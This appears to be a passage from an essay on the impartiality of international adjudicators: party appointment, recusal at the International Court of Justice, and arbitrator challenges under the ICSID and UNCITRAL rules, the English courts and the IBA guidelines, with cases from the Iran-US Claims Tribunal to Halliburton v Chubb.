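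*Practical Aspects of Arbitrating Claims Before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*, by Selby and Stewart, two American officials who worked on the claims, describes a tribunal of nine arbitrators. Iran and the United States each appointed three, and those six chose three more from other countries. If the six could not agree, the chief judge of the Dutch Supreme Court chose for them as the outside appointing authority. The nine usually sat in three chambers, each with an Iranian, an American and a chairman from a third country. Most awards to private American claimants were paid from an account that began with $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets.

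Iran claimed the right to unilaterally disqualify Judge Mangård, who chaired one of the chambers of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, for an alleged lack of neutrality. He kept his seat after two decisions on the dispute, both titled *Re Judge N. Mangård* (1982), one by the Tribunal in January and the other by the Appointing Authority in March.

Relations were poor in the other chambers too. Shafei Shafeiei, an Iranian arbitrator, refused to sign some of his chamber's awards in 1983. In a protest now online as Shafeiei (2020), he accused colleagues of "lies, hypocrisy and duplicity" and singled out a former head of France's highest court. In Mahmoud Kashani's chamber, the American member reluctantly joined an award that he thought was full of errors. He explained why in an opinion that is also online (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 2020). He would have found it easier to dissent,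 but Kashani had already dissented, and there could be no decision without a second vote for the chairman's position.

Kashani and Shafeiei assaulted Mangård on 3 September 1984. President Reagan, whose government was one of the two involved, described the attack in a report to Congress that October as unprovoked and an attempt to exclude Mangård from the tribunal (Reagan Library, 2024). One of the attackers was reportedly also thinking of an audience at home. The catalogue entry for the College of William and Mary's *The Iranian arbitrator who attacked a Swedish Claims Tribunal judge* (1985), a collection of press material, says that he told his government about the plan in advance and wanted to strengthen his radical credentials. He later ran for president of Iran and lost. The entry is weak evidence about his motive, because it is at best a summary of press reports and it dates the attack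 to 6 September.

The tribunal suspended its proceedings from 5 September and postponed that autumn's hearings indefinitely. It set up a special chamber to handle only withdrawals, terminations and settlements. The United States formally challenged both men, in case Iran did not remove them voluntarily. On 29 November Iran, which had appointed the attackers, also appointed their replacements, who took up their duties on 15 January 1985, according to a later presidential report from the Reagan Library (1985). The assault had disrupted the tribunal for more than four months.

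Few tribunals operate between governments as hostile as these were, so the assault doesn't show how appointees usually behave. The voting difficulty in Kashani's chamber is probably more typical. If one side's appointee reliably dissents, the chairman needs the other side's appointee for a majority. That appointee must then either accept an award he thinks is wrong or leave the chamber unable to make one.

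### Slovenia's arbitrator and its agent

The Croatia–Slovenia arbitration failed more quietly. In 2009 the two countries agreed to arbitrate their land and sea boundary, which helped clear the way for Croatia to join the European Union. Gilbert Guillaume, a former ICJ president, chaired the five-member tribunal, and Vaughan Lowe and Bruno Simma were the other neutral members. Croatia appointed Budislav Vukas, and Slovenia appointed Jernej Sekolec, a former secretary of UNCITRAL, which produced the model arbitration rules.

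In July 2015 newspapers in Serbia and Croatia published recordings of telephone calls between Sekolec and Simona Drenik, one of Slovenia's agents in the case. The hearing had ended the year before, and the arbitrators were deliberating in secret. Sekolec told Drenik which way the tribunal was leaning, and the two discussed how to put further points to the other arbitrators. Both resigned within a day or so of publication. Croatia's parliament voted to abandon the arbitration, and Vukas resigned too.

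Slovenia replaced Sekolec with Ronny Abraham, then president of the ICJ, who stepped down within days. Neither state filled its empty seat after that, so Guillaume appointed Rolf Fife of Norway and Nicolas Michel of Switzerland, and the tribunal no longer had any party appointees.

The new tribunal had to decide whether the case could continue. In a partial award of June 2016, it found that Slovenia had breached the arbitration agreement, but that the breach did not entitle Croatia to end the agreement. The tribunal thought it could still reach a fair decision with two new members. It drew the boundary in June 2017, and Croatia refused to accept the result.

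Lawyers who would keep party appointment under stricter rules can point out that the contacts were already forbidden. Abolitionists reply that no safeguard inside the arbitration detected them. The other four arbitrators learned of them because someone recorded the calls and gave the recordings to the press. Nobody knows how many similar conversations have stayed private, and a rule against secret contact is hard to enforce when both the arbitrator and the party want to break it.

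### Courts and panels that do without

Kirchmair's main precedent is the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Article 55 of the American Convention on Human Rights closely follows Article 31 of the ICJ Statute, and for years states appointed judges ad hoc in cases that individuals had brought against them. This meant that the state had a judge of its choice while the alleged victim did not. Meanwhile, many elected judges had begun to withdraw voluntarily from cases against their own countries.

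Argentina asked the Court whether this arrangement was compatible with equality between the parties and an impartial bench. In Advisory Opinion OC-20/09, of September 2009, the Court held that states could appoint judges ad hoc only in cases between states. It also held that a judge who is a national of the respondent state must not take part in a case brought by an individual, partly because a judge's nationality affects how people perceive the justice they receive. The Court's new rules of procedure, in force from January 2010, included both points.

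Kirchmair uses this history to show that judges can start such a change by their own conduct. The history gives less support to his conclusion about the ICJ, because the Inter-American Court kept judges ad hoc for disputes between states, the only contentious cases the ICJ hears.

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights has a broader rule. Article 22 of its founding protocol bars a judge from any case to which the judge's own state is a party, regardless of who brought it, and the protocol does not provide for judges ad hoc. The great powers rejected this approach in 1920.

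At the World Trade Organization (WTO), citizens of the disputing states may not sit on a panel unless the parties agree otherwise. The same rule applies to citizens of states that have joined as third parties because of a substantial interest in the dispute. The secretariat proposes panellists, and if the parties cannot agree within twenty days, either can ask the Director-General to appoint the panel. The parties can therefore influence who sits, but neither appoints a panellist of its own. The WTO did not apply this rule to its Appellate Body, whose members served in rotation regardless of nationality.

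The European Union wants to replace party appointment in investment disputes with standing courts. Its 2016 trade agreement with Canada provides for a tribunal of five nationals of EU states, five Canadians and five people from other countries. A joint committee of the two sides appoints them in advance. Three members hear each case, one from each group, and the one from outside the EU and Canada presides. The tribunal's president assigns them by a rotation designed to be random and unpredictable. The investor has no part in choosing them, and the respondent state cannot choose who hears a particular claim.

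This design mainly guards against adjudicators chosen by a disputing party. It places few limits on nationality, so a Canadian may hear a claim against Canada. ICSID generally does the reverse, letting the parties choose arbitrators but restricting the appointment of their nationals. Governments in UNCITRAL's Working Group III have been negotiating a statute for a wider standing body, whose members the participating states would also select before any dispute arose.

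### Hiding who made the appointment

Blind appointment lets each party choose an arbitrator without the arbitrator knowing which party it was. The International Institute for Conflict Prevention and Resolution (CPR), an American arbitration body, calls its version a screened selection process. As Aceris Law explains, CPR sends the parties a list of candidates, along with any facts that might cast doubt on their independence or impartiality. Each party has ten days to rank its top three and object to anyone it considers partial. CPR then appoints a candidate for each side, moving down the ranking if an objection succeeds. Neither CPR nor the parties may tell the two arbitrators which side selected them. As of October 2017, Aceris Law knew of no reported case under the rule.

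Blinding, or hiding from arbitrators which party appointed them, is meant to reduce the affiliation effect, a leaning that the appointment itself produces. It can't remove the selection effect, because parties may still pick someone who already leans their way. Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* describes an experiment with 266 participants that found a strong affiliation effect and suggested that blinding could reduce it. *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* (2016) also calls the method promising, because the parties still take part in forming the tribunal, but warns of practical problems.

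The most obvious problem with blind appointment is that arbitrators may guess who appointed them. Florence Jaeger, a reader of the Wolters Kluwer post, objected that an arbitrator with known views would work it out once the legal arguments began. Guessing would be easier still in a dispute between states if an arbitrator shared a party's nationality. Blinding also depends on the parties' honesty. Slovenia's agent was willing to discuss secret deliberations by telephone, and someone willing to do that would hardly hesitate to tell an arbitrator who had picked him.

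Blinding would preserve only some of the benefits that defenders claim for party appointment. An arbitrator could still be the dissenter Rogers describes, since challenging colleagues depends on what the arbitrator already believes. But an arbitrator who didn't know which party had appointed them couldn't carry out what Elihu Lauterpacht calls a special obligation to see that the appointing party's arguments get a full hearing.

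### Whether the influence simply moves elsewhere

If the parties do not choose the members, another person or institution must, and they have interests too. *Don't rage against the machine* argues against Paulsson that self-interest affects appointments by institutions as well as by parties. Paulsson himself lists capture and entrenchment among the evils that arbitral institutions must fight. In the Costa Rica case, an ICSID lawyer serving as the tribunal's secretary left to join the respondent's law firm, and the claimant then challenged all three arbitrators. The challenge failed, but it took nine months to decide.

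Paulsson concedes he has no answer to a party that doesn't trust the institution and wants to name one arbitrator to reduce the risk of a "runaway tribunal". He thinks institutions must earn that trust, and that parties can stay involved in the meantime. He suggests, for example, that the presiding arbitrator could propose compatible colleagues for both sides to rank, or that each side could veto one or two of the other's nominees.

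A party to a case wants to win it, while an appointing institution usually has no stake in which side wins. Appointing judges in advance and assigning them to cases at random limits the appointer's influence further, because nobody knows at the time of appointment which disputes a judge will hear. The appointer can still favour a certain kind of judge, but that gives it less influence than choosing a judge for a known dispute.

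The power to appoint adjudicators remains real when the appointers share interests. In a standing investment court, governments would select everyone who hears claims against governments. Their desire to protect their own investors abroad may restrain them, but investors would have no equivalent say in the selection.

The ICJ has a similar problem. In 2016 it dismissed cases in which the Marshall Islands had accused Britain, India and Pakistan of failing to negotiate on nuclear disarmament. Freya Baetens and Tim Kluwen, whom Kirchmair cites, point out that six of the eight judges who found no legal dispute came from states with nuclear weapons. Kirchmair's proposal would have removed at most one of the six from each case. Excluding the parties' own nationals therefore leaves judges from other interested states on the bench, though the votes do not prove that nationality decided the matter.

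The WTO's bar on citizens of third parties partly addresses that problem, but it cannot stop a state from blocking appointments. Appointing someone to the Appellate Body required the consent of every WTO member. The United States, which objected to how the body was deciding cases, blocked new appointments from 2017. By December 2019 the body had too few members to hear a new appeal, and the last member's term ended in November 2020.

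## Recusal at the International Court of Justice

Judges whom no party chose can still have an interest in a case, like the judges from nuclear-armed states who heard the Marshall Islands' claims. Conflict rules can apply to any judge, however they were chosen. Lawyers who take the third position would therefore keep both the judge ad hoc and the national judge, and would use rules on earlier work, outside jobs and public statements to exclude unsuitable people from particular cases.

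Donoghue (2022), in *Speech of Judge Joan E. Donoghue*, defended the use of judges ad hoc before the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, while she was the ICJ's President. She accepted that nationality, like legal training and earlier work, affects how a judge approaches a case. But she thought that removing national judges would be a convincing alternative only if judges ad hoc existed mainly to cancel an opposing vote. Even a judge ad hoc who voted slavishly for the appointing state would give it one vote out of sixteen or seventeen, which she considered of very limited value. She thought the real value of judges ad hoc lay in the task Elihu Lauterpacht described, making sure that the Court fully appreciates a party's arguments.

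Donoghue traced this view to the drafters of 1920, who wanted states to have confidence in the Court. Root thought a state would be reassured to have "at least one person upon the Court who is able to understand them". Édouard Descamps, another member of the Committee, expected states to be reassured that "their case will be defended as they wish it to be done", which is much harder to reconcile with impartiality. Conflict rules can allow a state a judge who understands it while excluding one who would act as its advocate. If the vote matters as little as Donoghue thinks, a state loses little when the rules exclude a partisan, because the other judges would probably have discounted that person's arguments.

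### What the Statute forbids

Article 17 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice bars elected judges from acting in any case as counsel, advocate or agent (a state's formal representative before the Court). It also bars a judge from deciding a case in which he or she has already taken part, whether for one of the parties, as a member of another court or a commission of enquiry, "or in any other capacity". The last phrase is broad, but the word "case" limits it. A diplomat may have spent years on a conflict without taking part in the case that later reaches the Court.

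Article 24 can cover situations that Article 17 does not. A judge who sees "some special reason" not to sit informs the President, and a President who sees such a reason notifies the judge. If they disagree, the Court decides. The Statute does not define "special reason", and Kirchmair's proposal to treat nationality as one depends on the lack of a definition. According to Juliette McIntyre's *From One ICJ to Another* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Judges Fleischhauer, Higgins and Kooijmans did not sit in proceedings to revise a judgment between Bosnia and Yugoslavia because they had earlier expressed views on related matters.

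Article 18 governs dismissal from the Court altogether, which requires all the other members to agree that the judge "has ceased to fulfill the required conditions". Under the International Court of Justice's *Rules of Court (1978)*, the judge first receives a written statement of the grounds and evidence, and can answer it at a private meeting. The others then meet without the judge, and each must give an opinion. A single colleague can therefore block a dismissal, whereas a majority can exclude a judge from one case under Article 24.

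The Statute's ban on acting as counsel does not cover judges ad hoc, so the Statute would allow a lawyer to sit as judge ad hoc in one case while pleading another before the same bench. Such a lawyer would be trying to persuade judges he was also deliberating with, and might hesitate to support a legal rule that would hurt his client.

The Court addresses conflicts between roles in its Practice Directions, which give guidance to states that appear before it. In Practice Direction VII, the Court asks parties not to choose as judge ad hoc someone who is acting, or has recently acted, as agent, counsel or advocate in another case before the Court, and not to hire a serving judge ad hoc to plead in another case. In Practice Direction VIII, it asks them not to hire people who were recently judges or senior officials of the Court. Giemza (2024), in *Moonlighting Revisited*, describes the rule for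 judges ad hoc as a prohibition on "double hatting", although both directions are addressed to the parties.

### Who can object, and what the public learns

A party that knows of a possible conflict involving an elected judge writes to the President in confidence. The President informs the members of the Court, who decide whether the judge may sit. The Rules do not give the party a hearing or a right to see the judge's reply.

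Parties have a clearer right to object to a judge ad hoc, whom one side chooses. The Registrar, the Court's chief administrator, sends each party's choice to the other side, which can comment within a fixed time. If the other party objects or the Court has doubts, the Court decides the matter, after hearing the parties if necessary. Scrutiny at this stage is therefore more open than it is for judges elected by the United Nations.

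These provisions do not require the Court to publish its decision or explain a judge's absence. In December 2025 Judge Bogdan Aurescu took no part in an order in Ukraine's case against Russia. *The Allegations of Genocide Case and Russia's Judge Ad Hoc*, Miłosz Gapsa's post on EJIL: Talk!, does not explain why. One reader assumed that Aurescu had withdrawn because he had been Romania's agent when it intervened in the same case. Gapsa thought that Aurescu's time as Romania's foreign minister had probably also played a part. Either would be a respectable reason to withdraw, so the secrecy protected nobody's reputation and left outsiders to guess.

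Judges can also settle recusal questions informally. McIntyre recounts that President Percy Spender, without using the Article 24 procedure, pressed Judge Zafrulla Khan to step aside from the South West Africa cases, which ended in 1966.

### South Africa's objections

South Africa made the early objections. Ethiopia and Liberia had sued it over its rule of South West Africa, now Namibia, and in March 1965 the Court refused South Africa's application about the composition of the bench.

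The dispute returned in the advisory proceedings on Namibia, where South Africa asked for a judge ad hoc and objected to Judges Zafrulla Khan, Platon Morozov and Luis Padilla Nervo. All three had represented their governments in United Nations bodies that dealt with South West Africa. In 1971 the Court issued three separate orders refusing to exclude them. According to a United Nations summary, it concluded that their statements and actions there as government representatives did not fall under Article 17.

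A delegate to the General Assembly usually presents a government's policy, which may differ from his own view of the law. The United Nations had also debated South West Africa since the 1940s, so a rule against anyone who had spoken for a government in its debates could have excluded many experienced candidates. But South Africa's complaint had some substance, because the Court had to advise on the effects of United Nations decisions about the territory, and three of its judges had worked in the bodies that dealt with the matter.

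### Judge Elaraby and the wall

In December 2003 the General Assembly asked the Court for an advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory. Israel objected to Nabil Elaraby, the Egyptian judge. He had been legal adviser to Egypt's foreign ministry and to its delegation at the 1978 Camp David talks with Israel, and had later represented Egypt at the United Nations. He had also discussed the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in a newspaper interview in August 2001.

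Israel argued that Elaraby had played "an active, official and public role as an advocate for a cause" now in dispute. It then sent the President a confidential letter on 15 January 2004. The International Court of Justice (2004) disclosed the letter's existence and subject in an order issued fifteen days later.

The Court rejected the objection by thirteen votes to one. It has fifteen members, so Elaraby presumably did not vote on his own position. The majority relied on the 1971 decisions. It found that in his earlier work he had acted as a diplomat, mostly many years before the question of the wall arose. The wall became an issue in the General Assembly's emergency session only after he had stopped attending it for Egypt. The majority also found that in the interview he had expressed no opinion on the question before the Court. It concluded that he had not previously taken part in the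 case.

Judge Buergenthal dissented because of the interview (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Buergenthal*). He thought a court must consider whether a judge's statements "create the impression" that the judge cannot deal with the issues fairly, and he cited the maxim that justice must also be seen to be done. On this approach, Israel had to show that Elaraby's words would give people good reason to doubt his fairness, but not that he was biased or had worked on the same case.

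The majority's test is easier to apply, since a judge either took part in a case or did not. It also makes it harder for a state to exclude judges it merely dislikes. But the majority's reasons all concerned Article 17, while Israel's complaint about the interview fits Article 24 more naturally. A judge can prejudge a dispute without having taken part in it, and the order left unclear how much a judge may say about a conflict before there is a special reason not to sit.

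Other international courts have moved closer to Buergenthal's position. Hernández (2012), in *Impartiality and Bias at the International Court of Justice*, notes that the European Court of Human Rights bars judges from a case if they have publicly expressed opinions "objectively capable of adversely affecting" their impartiality. In 2000 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected an objection to Judge Florence Mumba, who had belonged to a United Nations commission on the status of women, after asking whether a reasonable and properly informed observer would fear bias. This suggests that a court can take the appearance of bias seriously without removing every judge who has held a relevant post.

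When the Court gave its opinion on the wall that summer, Elaraby voted with the majority on every point. He also wrote a separate opinion, which he began by quoting an earlier judge on the duty to be impartial and detached. Hernández infers that the dispute over Elaraby's participation prompted this.

### Why the Court sets a high bar

The Court recruits mainly from people who have worked for governments. Hernández found that every elected judge in 2012 had served their own state as an ambassador, counsel, legal officer or head of a delegation. He cites Shabtai Rosenne, a historian of the Court, who noted that a foreign ministry's legal adviser has to form an opinion on most known international disputes. If such earlier opinions disqualified judges, the Court would struggle to find a full bench for any prominent conflict. It could recruit more academics and national judges, but many international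 law professors also advise governments.

Excluding a judge may also favour one side. Unless the excluded judge is a party's national, nobody takes their place, so a state that gets an unsympathetic judge excluded removes a likely vote against it. A party could also object to several judges at once, as South Africa did, and the Court needs nine for a quorum.

States can also object to judges for political reasons. When the United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case against it in January 1985, the State Department complained that presenting sensitive material to a court with two judges from Warsaw Pact countries would endanger national security. Manfred Lachs, the Polish judge, replied in a separate opinion that judges had to cut their ties with their governments on joining the Court. As Hernández notes, Lachs had voted for the American side in the Tehran hostages case. A rule that let the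 United States exclude him because of his country's alliance would also have let other states exclude American and British judges.

These are good reasons to reject objections based only on a judge's country or former job. They are less persuasive when a judge has publicly taken a view on the facts or the law of a dispute. Frédéric Mégret, whom Hernández also cites, has proposed factors for judging such statements. A court would ask how closely a statement relates to the case, how specific and recent it is, and whether it leaves the speaker open to contrary evidence. It would also consider whether the person spoke officially or privately, and as an expert or an activist. This approach requires more judgment than the majority's 2004 test, but the Court could adopt it under Article 24 without amending the Statute.

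### Judges who also worked as arbitrators

The Court has tightened its practice on outside work. For decades, some elected judges also sat as arbitrators, although Article 16 of the Court's Statute bans other professional work. When a United Nations budget committee raised the matter in the 1990s, the Court replied that the practice was lawful, dated back to its predecessor and involved only a few judges for short periods.

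By 2017 the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation critical of investment arbitration, had counted seven sitting and thirteen former judges who had worked on a total of 90 investment cases during or before their terms at the Court. Giemza later counted 217 appointments up to May 2022, including those made after a judge had left the Court; 90 of the 217 fell during a judge's term. Many were to ICSID annulment committees, which can set aside an award on limited grounds.

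Critics worried about the judges' workload and their income from arbitration. An ICJ judge earned around $170,000 a year, while a member of an annulment committee received an average of $95,000 per case in fees and expenses. States often hired the arbitrators, and the same states might appear before the judge in The Hague. A judge hoping for more arbitration work would have a reason to avoid displeasing them.

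In October 2018 Abdulqawi Yusuf, then President of the Court, told the General Assembly that the judges had decided to stop taking part in investment and commercial arbitration. Yusuf had given up his seat on an annulment committee when he became President that February. Judges Crawford, Donoghue and Tomka kept a combined eleven appointments they already had. Guidelines from 2020 allow sitting judges to arbitrate only disputes between states, and only one at a time.

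The guidelines leave it unclear whether a judge may join an annulment committee, since annulment is not strictly arbitration. They also allow judges to sit in arbitrations between states, which most resemble the Court's own work, but these appointments can cause disputes too. Mauritius, for example, challenged Judge Christopher Greenwood in the Chagos arbitration.

Giemza found balanced outcomes in the investment cases that ICJ judges decided, which did not support the suspicion that the judges favoured states. The case for the restriction therefore rests on workload and appearances. The Court was willing to act on appearances when it restricted its members' paid outside work, though it had not accepted that reasoning when Israel objected to Elaraby.

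### A vote before the oath

The Statute requires every judge, including a judge ad hoc, to make a solemn declaration of impartiality in open court before taking up any duties. In December 2025 Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, Russia's judge ad hoc, took part in an order before making the declaration.

The Court issued the order in the case that Ukraine filed two days after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022. It voted eleven to four to allow Russia to bring counter-claims. It held no hearing on them, so Tuzmukhamedov had no ordinary public sitting at which to make his declaration. He had made one in an earlier case between the two countries, but the Rules require a new declaration for each case.

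Gapsa argued in EJIL: Talk! that the Court had no basis for this and could have arranged a special sitting, as it had for an earlier judge ad hoc, Abdul Koroma. At first he thought the only precedents were two 1970s cases about French nuclear tests. A reader listed several more, including orders in which Giorgio Gaja, Hilary Charlesworth and Donald McRae took part as judges ad hoc before making their declarations. Gapsa accepted the examples but still thought the practice contradicted the Statute.

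Another reader pointed out that excluding the judge ad hoc would have left Russia without its chosen judge while Ukraine's took part. This is a fair reason to include him, but he could also have taken part if the Court had first held a short public sitting for his declaration. None of the other judges objected, and the margin was wide enough that one vote could not have changed the result. Still, the declaration is one of the few public safeguards on a party-chosen judge, and it takes the Court very little effort to require it before the judge takes part.

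### Judge Sebutinde's remarks

Julia Sebutinde of Uganda, the Court's Vice-President, supported Israel on every measure in the Gaza case in January 2024. On 10 August 2025 she spoke about her dissent at a church in Kampala. According to a Ugandan newspaper, she said that "the Lord is counting on me to stand on the side of Israel" and described events in the Middle East as signs of the End Times.

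The International Commission of Jurists' *ICJ communication to the International Court of Justice* (2025) asked President Iwasawa to investigate. It also asked the Court to remove Sebutinde from the Gaza case during the investigation and to take remedial action if the quotations proved accurate. The Commission is a non-governmental organisation of judges and lawyers that shares an abbreviation with the Court but has no link to it.

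McIntyre thought the remarks created at least a perception of bias and that Sebutinde should step aside, because she appeared to have declared, on religious grounds, how she would vote in a case that was still going on. McIntyre did not object to the dissent itself, since dissenting can show independence of mind. Sebutinde was talking about an opinion she had already delivered, so she may only have been describing how she felt when she wrote it. Even so, a party that read the remarks could reasonably doubt that its arguments would make any difference to her. The doubt is stronger than in Elaraby's case because Sebutinde was a sitting judge speaking about pending proceedings.

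McIntyre nevertheless criticised the letter, fearing that a prominent organisation's public demand for a particular result would make the Court look as if it had bowed to pressure, whatever it decided. The demand for immediate removal is open to that criticism because it came before anyone had confirmed the quotations. The request for an investigation seems easier to defend, since the Rules give outsiders no procedure for reporting a possible conflict and the President can act under Article 24 without waiting for a party.

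Sebutinde remained on the Court and evidently took part in the December 2025 order in Ukraine's case, since Aurescu and Phoebe Okowa were the only members who did not. This does not settle whether she will help decide the Gaza case, because Article 24 applies to one case at a time, and a judge and the President can agree under it on whether the judge should sit without a public ruling.

### The judges elected in 2026

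Danny Danon, the Israeli ambassador who complained about Hmoud's election, objected more broadly to judges who had "previously taken positions against Israel". Ynet reported that Hmoud had also represented Jordan against Israel in the advisory proceedings on the wall and in the 2024 proceedings on Israel's policies in the West Bank. Danon also complained about another judge, whom he did not name, who had advised on a case against Israel. The Times of Israel noted that this description fitted two of the winners, Okowa and Dapo Akande. Okowa had been counsel for Namibia in the 2024 proceedings, and Akande had been counsel for Japan.

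Article 17 would bar all three from the advisory proceedings in which they took part, but the Court has already given its opinions in them, and South Africa's genocide claim is a separate case. Okowa and Akande argued for clients, and a barrister's argument is poor evidence of what the barrister believes. A stricter court might still ask whether the 2024 opinion settled legal questions that the Gaza case raises again.

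The objection to Hmoud is more serious. In a Security Council speech in October 2023, he accused Israel of "ethnic cleansing" and war crimes during the military campaign that South Africa challenged two months later. Like Elaraby, he was speaking as a diplomat before the case began. But in 2004 the Court also relied on the fact that most of Elaraby's activities were long past and that he had not commented on the question before it. Hmoud's statement was recent and concerned much of the conduct now in dispute.

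Ynet quoted Danon as saying that a judge had "wrongly declared that Israel was committing genocide". The accusations reported from October 2023 were grave but did not include genocide, the question the Court must decide. Hmoud could probably sit under the majority's reasoning of 2004, but his participation would be much harder to defend under Buergenthal's test.

Israel did not complain about François Alabrune, the new French judge, but he may have a clearer problem under Article 17. He represented France in the genocide cases that Ukraine brought against Russia and The Gambia brought against Myanmar. If either is still pending when his term begins in 2027, he would be in much the same position as Aurescu.

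Israel's formal opportunity to object comes during the Gaza case, through a confidential letter to the President. The last written pleading in the case is due in 2029, so the judges elected in 2026 will probably be on the bench for the final judgment. If the Court adopted a test strict enough to exclude Hmoud, it could hardly let Sebutinde sit, because her reported remarks were about the case itself.

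## Disclosure and challenge in arbitration

A state that doubts an elected ICJ judge can only write to the President in confidence. In arbitration, it can file a formal challenge, read the arbitrator's answer and get a ruling. Arbitration probably needs such a procedure more than the ICJ does, because many arbitrators also work as lawyers for companies or governments, and an arbitrator's next appointment may come from a party or law firm in the current case.

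### A challenge from appointment to replacement

In 2008 Burlington Resources, an American oil company, brought an ICSID claim against Ecuador over a tax on oil revenues. Burlington appointed Francisco Orrego Vicuña, a Chilean international lawyer, and Ecuador appointed Brigitte Stern. Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler presided.

An ICSID arbitrator signs a declaration at the start that discloses relationships with the parties, and must report new ones as they arise. In July 2013, some months after the tribunal had found Ecuador liable for expropriation, Ecuador proposed disqualifying Orrego Vicuña. It said that Freshfields, Burlington's law firm, had appointed him in a series of other cases and that he had breached his disclosure duty by not keeping the parties informed. It also accused him of favouring Burlington during the proceedings.

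A party has to object quickly or it loses the right to. ICSID's rules used to require it to act "promptly". Since July 2022 they have set a limit of 21 days from the formation of the tribunal, or from the day the party knew or should have known the facts. The UNCITRAL Rules allow fifteen days. The Permanent Court of Arbitration doubled that to thirty in its 2012 rules because, as *“Late-in-the-Game” Arbitrator Challenges and Resignations* (2015) explains, states sometimes need longer to check for conflicts. These limits stop a party from holding back an objection until it sees how the case is going. They also mean a party has to keep track of an arbitrator's other work. Ecuador's complaint about an arbitrator's repeat appointments failed because it came too late.

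The arbitrator then replies. Orrego Vicuña defended himself, but he ended by questioning how Ecuador's lawyers had obtained correspondence from another case and suggesting that they had behaved unethically.

His two colleagues had to decide the challenge but could not agree, so the decision passed to the Chairman of ICSID's Administrative Council, Jim Yong Kim. In December 2013 Kim disqualified Orrego Vicuña because of the reply. He found that the remarks about Ecuador's lawyers did nothing to answer the challenge, and that an outsider would see in them an apparent lack of impartiality towards Ecuador.

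Burlington had made the original appointment, so it also chose the replacement, Stephen Drymer. The case resumed where it had stopped and ended with an award in 2017. If a party's appointee resigns without the tribunal's consent, the Chairman chooses the replacement instead. This rule discourages a party from arranging a resignation to get a more useful arbitrator.

Orrego Vicuña lost his seat because of a few sentences in his own defence, and nobody ruled on whether Freshfields had appointed him too often. Under ICSID's current rules, an arbitrator replying to a challenge may give only factual information, which should make that kind of mistake rarer.

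Under the UNCITRAL procedure, the other party can agree to the challenge or the arbitrator can withdraw, and neither step counts as an admission that the challenge was justified. If neither happens within fifteen days, the challenger can take the matter to the appointing authority.

### How much doubt is enough

Under the UNCITRAL Rules, a party can challenge an arbitrator when circumstances give rise to "justifiable doubts" about the arbitrator's impartiality or independence. The doubts must be ones a reasonable outsider would share, but the challenger does not have to prove bias.

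The ICSID Convention appears to set a higher bar. The challenger must show a "manifest lack" of the qualities an arbitrator needs, including that they "may be relied upon to exercise independent judgment". The first ICSID challenge, in the *Amco* case of 1982, shows how high the bar once was. Reed Smith's *Challenges to Arbitrators under the ICSID Convention and Rules* lists several grounds for Indonesia's objection, including that the claimants' appointee had given tax advice to the businessman behind the claimant companies. The other two arbitrators kept him on the tribunal.

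The decision in *Blue Bank v Venezuela* made arbitrators easier to disqualify in November 2013, a month before the Burlington decision. Blue Bank, a Barbados company, appointed José María Alonso, a partner in the Madrid office of Baker & McKenzie. The firm's New York and Caracas offices were representing another investor, Longreef, in a separate claim against Venezuela. Alonso said that he had nothing to do with that case and that his pay depended mainly on the Madrid office's results.

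Blue Bank had also challenged Venezuela's appointee, Santiago Torres Bernárdez, over his repeat appointments. Because two of the three arbitrators were under challenge, Kim again had to decide. Torres Bernárdez resigned before the ruling. Kim disqualified Alonso, citing the shared firm name, Alonso's seat on the firm's global arbitration committee and the word "primarily", which implied that some of his pay came from elsewhere. The two claims also raised similar issues, so Alonso would probably have had to decide points that mattered to his firm's other client.

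Kim held that a challenger need only establish an appearance of dependence or bias, based on a third party's reasonable assessment of the evidence. On his reading, "manifest" means evident or obvious, and has little to do with how serious the problem is. Later ICSID decisions have largely followed him, which brings the test closer to "justifiable doubts". The two tests still differ, because a doubt can be reasonable without being obvious.

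English courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias. They apply the same test to arbitrators appointed by a party, a court or an institution. Lack of independence is not a separate ground for removal in English law, so an arbitrator's ties matter only if they cast doubt on the arbitrator's impartiality.

The leading case arose from the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Halliburton, which had done cementing work on the well, settled the claims against it and asked its insurer, Chubb, to pay. Chubb refused. The two companies each chose an arbitrator but could not agree on a chairman, so the High Court appointed Kenneth Rokison, whom Chubb had proposed. He later accepted two more appointments in disputes about the same disaster, without telling Halliburton. One came from Chubb, which was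 resisting a similar claim by Transocean, the rig's owner.

Halliburton feared that in the second case Chubb would learn things it could use in the first, and that Rokison would hear arguments Halliburton could not answer. The UK Supreme Court held in *Halliburton Company v Chubb Bermuda Insurance Ltd* (2020) that Rokison had a legal duty to disclose the Chubb appointment and had broken it, but it unanimously refused to remove him.

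The judges assessed whether Rokison should have disclosed the appointment by the circumstances when he accepted it, and whether he appeared biased by what was known when the High Court heard Halliburton's application. By then he had explained that a preliminary issue would probably decide the later cases, as it did, and that he would consider resigning from them if it did not. He had received no secret payment, and the law on disclosure had been unclear.

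An arbitrator can therefore breach the duty to disclose and keep the seat. The breach still matters, because under the Court's approach an observer counts the silence as one reason for suspicion among others. If every omission led to removal, parties would search an arbitrator's past for trivial omissions whenever a case went badly.

The Arbitration Act 2025 has since put the duty into statute for England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Since August 2025 arbitrators have had to disclose, as soon as reasonably practical, any circumstances that might reasonably give rise to justifiable doubts about their impartiality. The parties cannot contract out of this duty. It also covers facts that an arbitrator ought reasonably to have known, which goes further than the Supreme Court's judgment. Slaughter and May's *Halliburton v Chubb* notes that the court left open whether arbitrators must make enquiries.

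### Red, orange and green lists

General tests are too broad to settle whether an arbitrator should disclose a former client or a dinner with opposing counsel. Since 2004, the International Bar Association (IBA), a worldwide organisation of lawyers, has tried to answer such questions with lists of common situations. The lists are meant to make practice more consistent and avoid unnecessary challenges and removals, according to the text in Aceris Law's *Comparison of 2014 and 2024 IBA Guidelines* (2024). The current version is the IBA's *Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration* (2024).

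The red list has two parts. Conflicts in the first part disqualify an arbitrator even if both parties consent, for example when the arbitrator is an employee of a party. The parties can waive conflicts in the second part if they know all the facts and expressly agree, for example when the arbitrator has already given one of them legal advice on the dispute.

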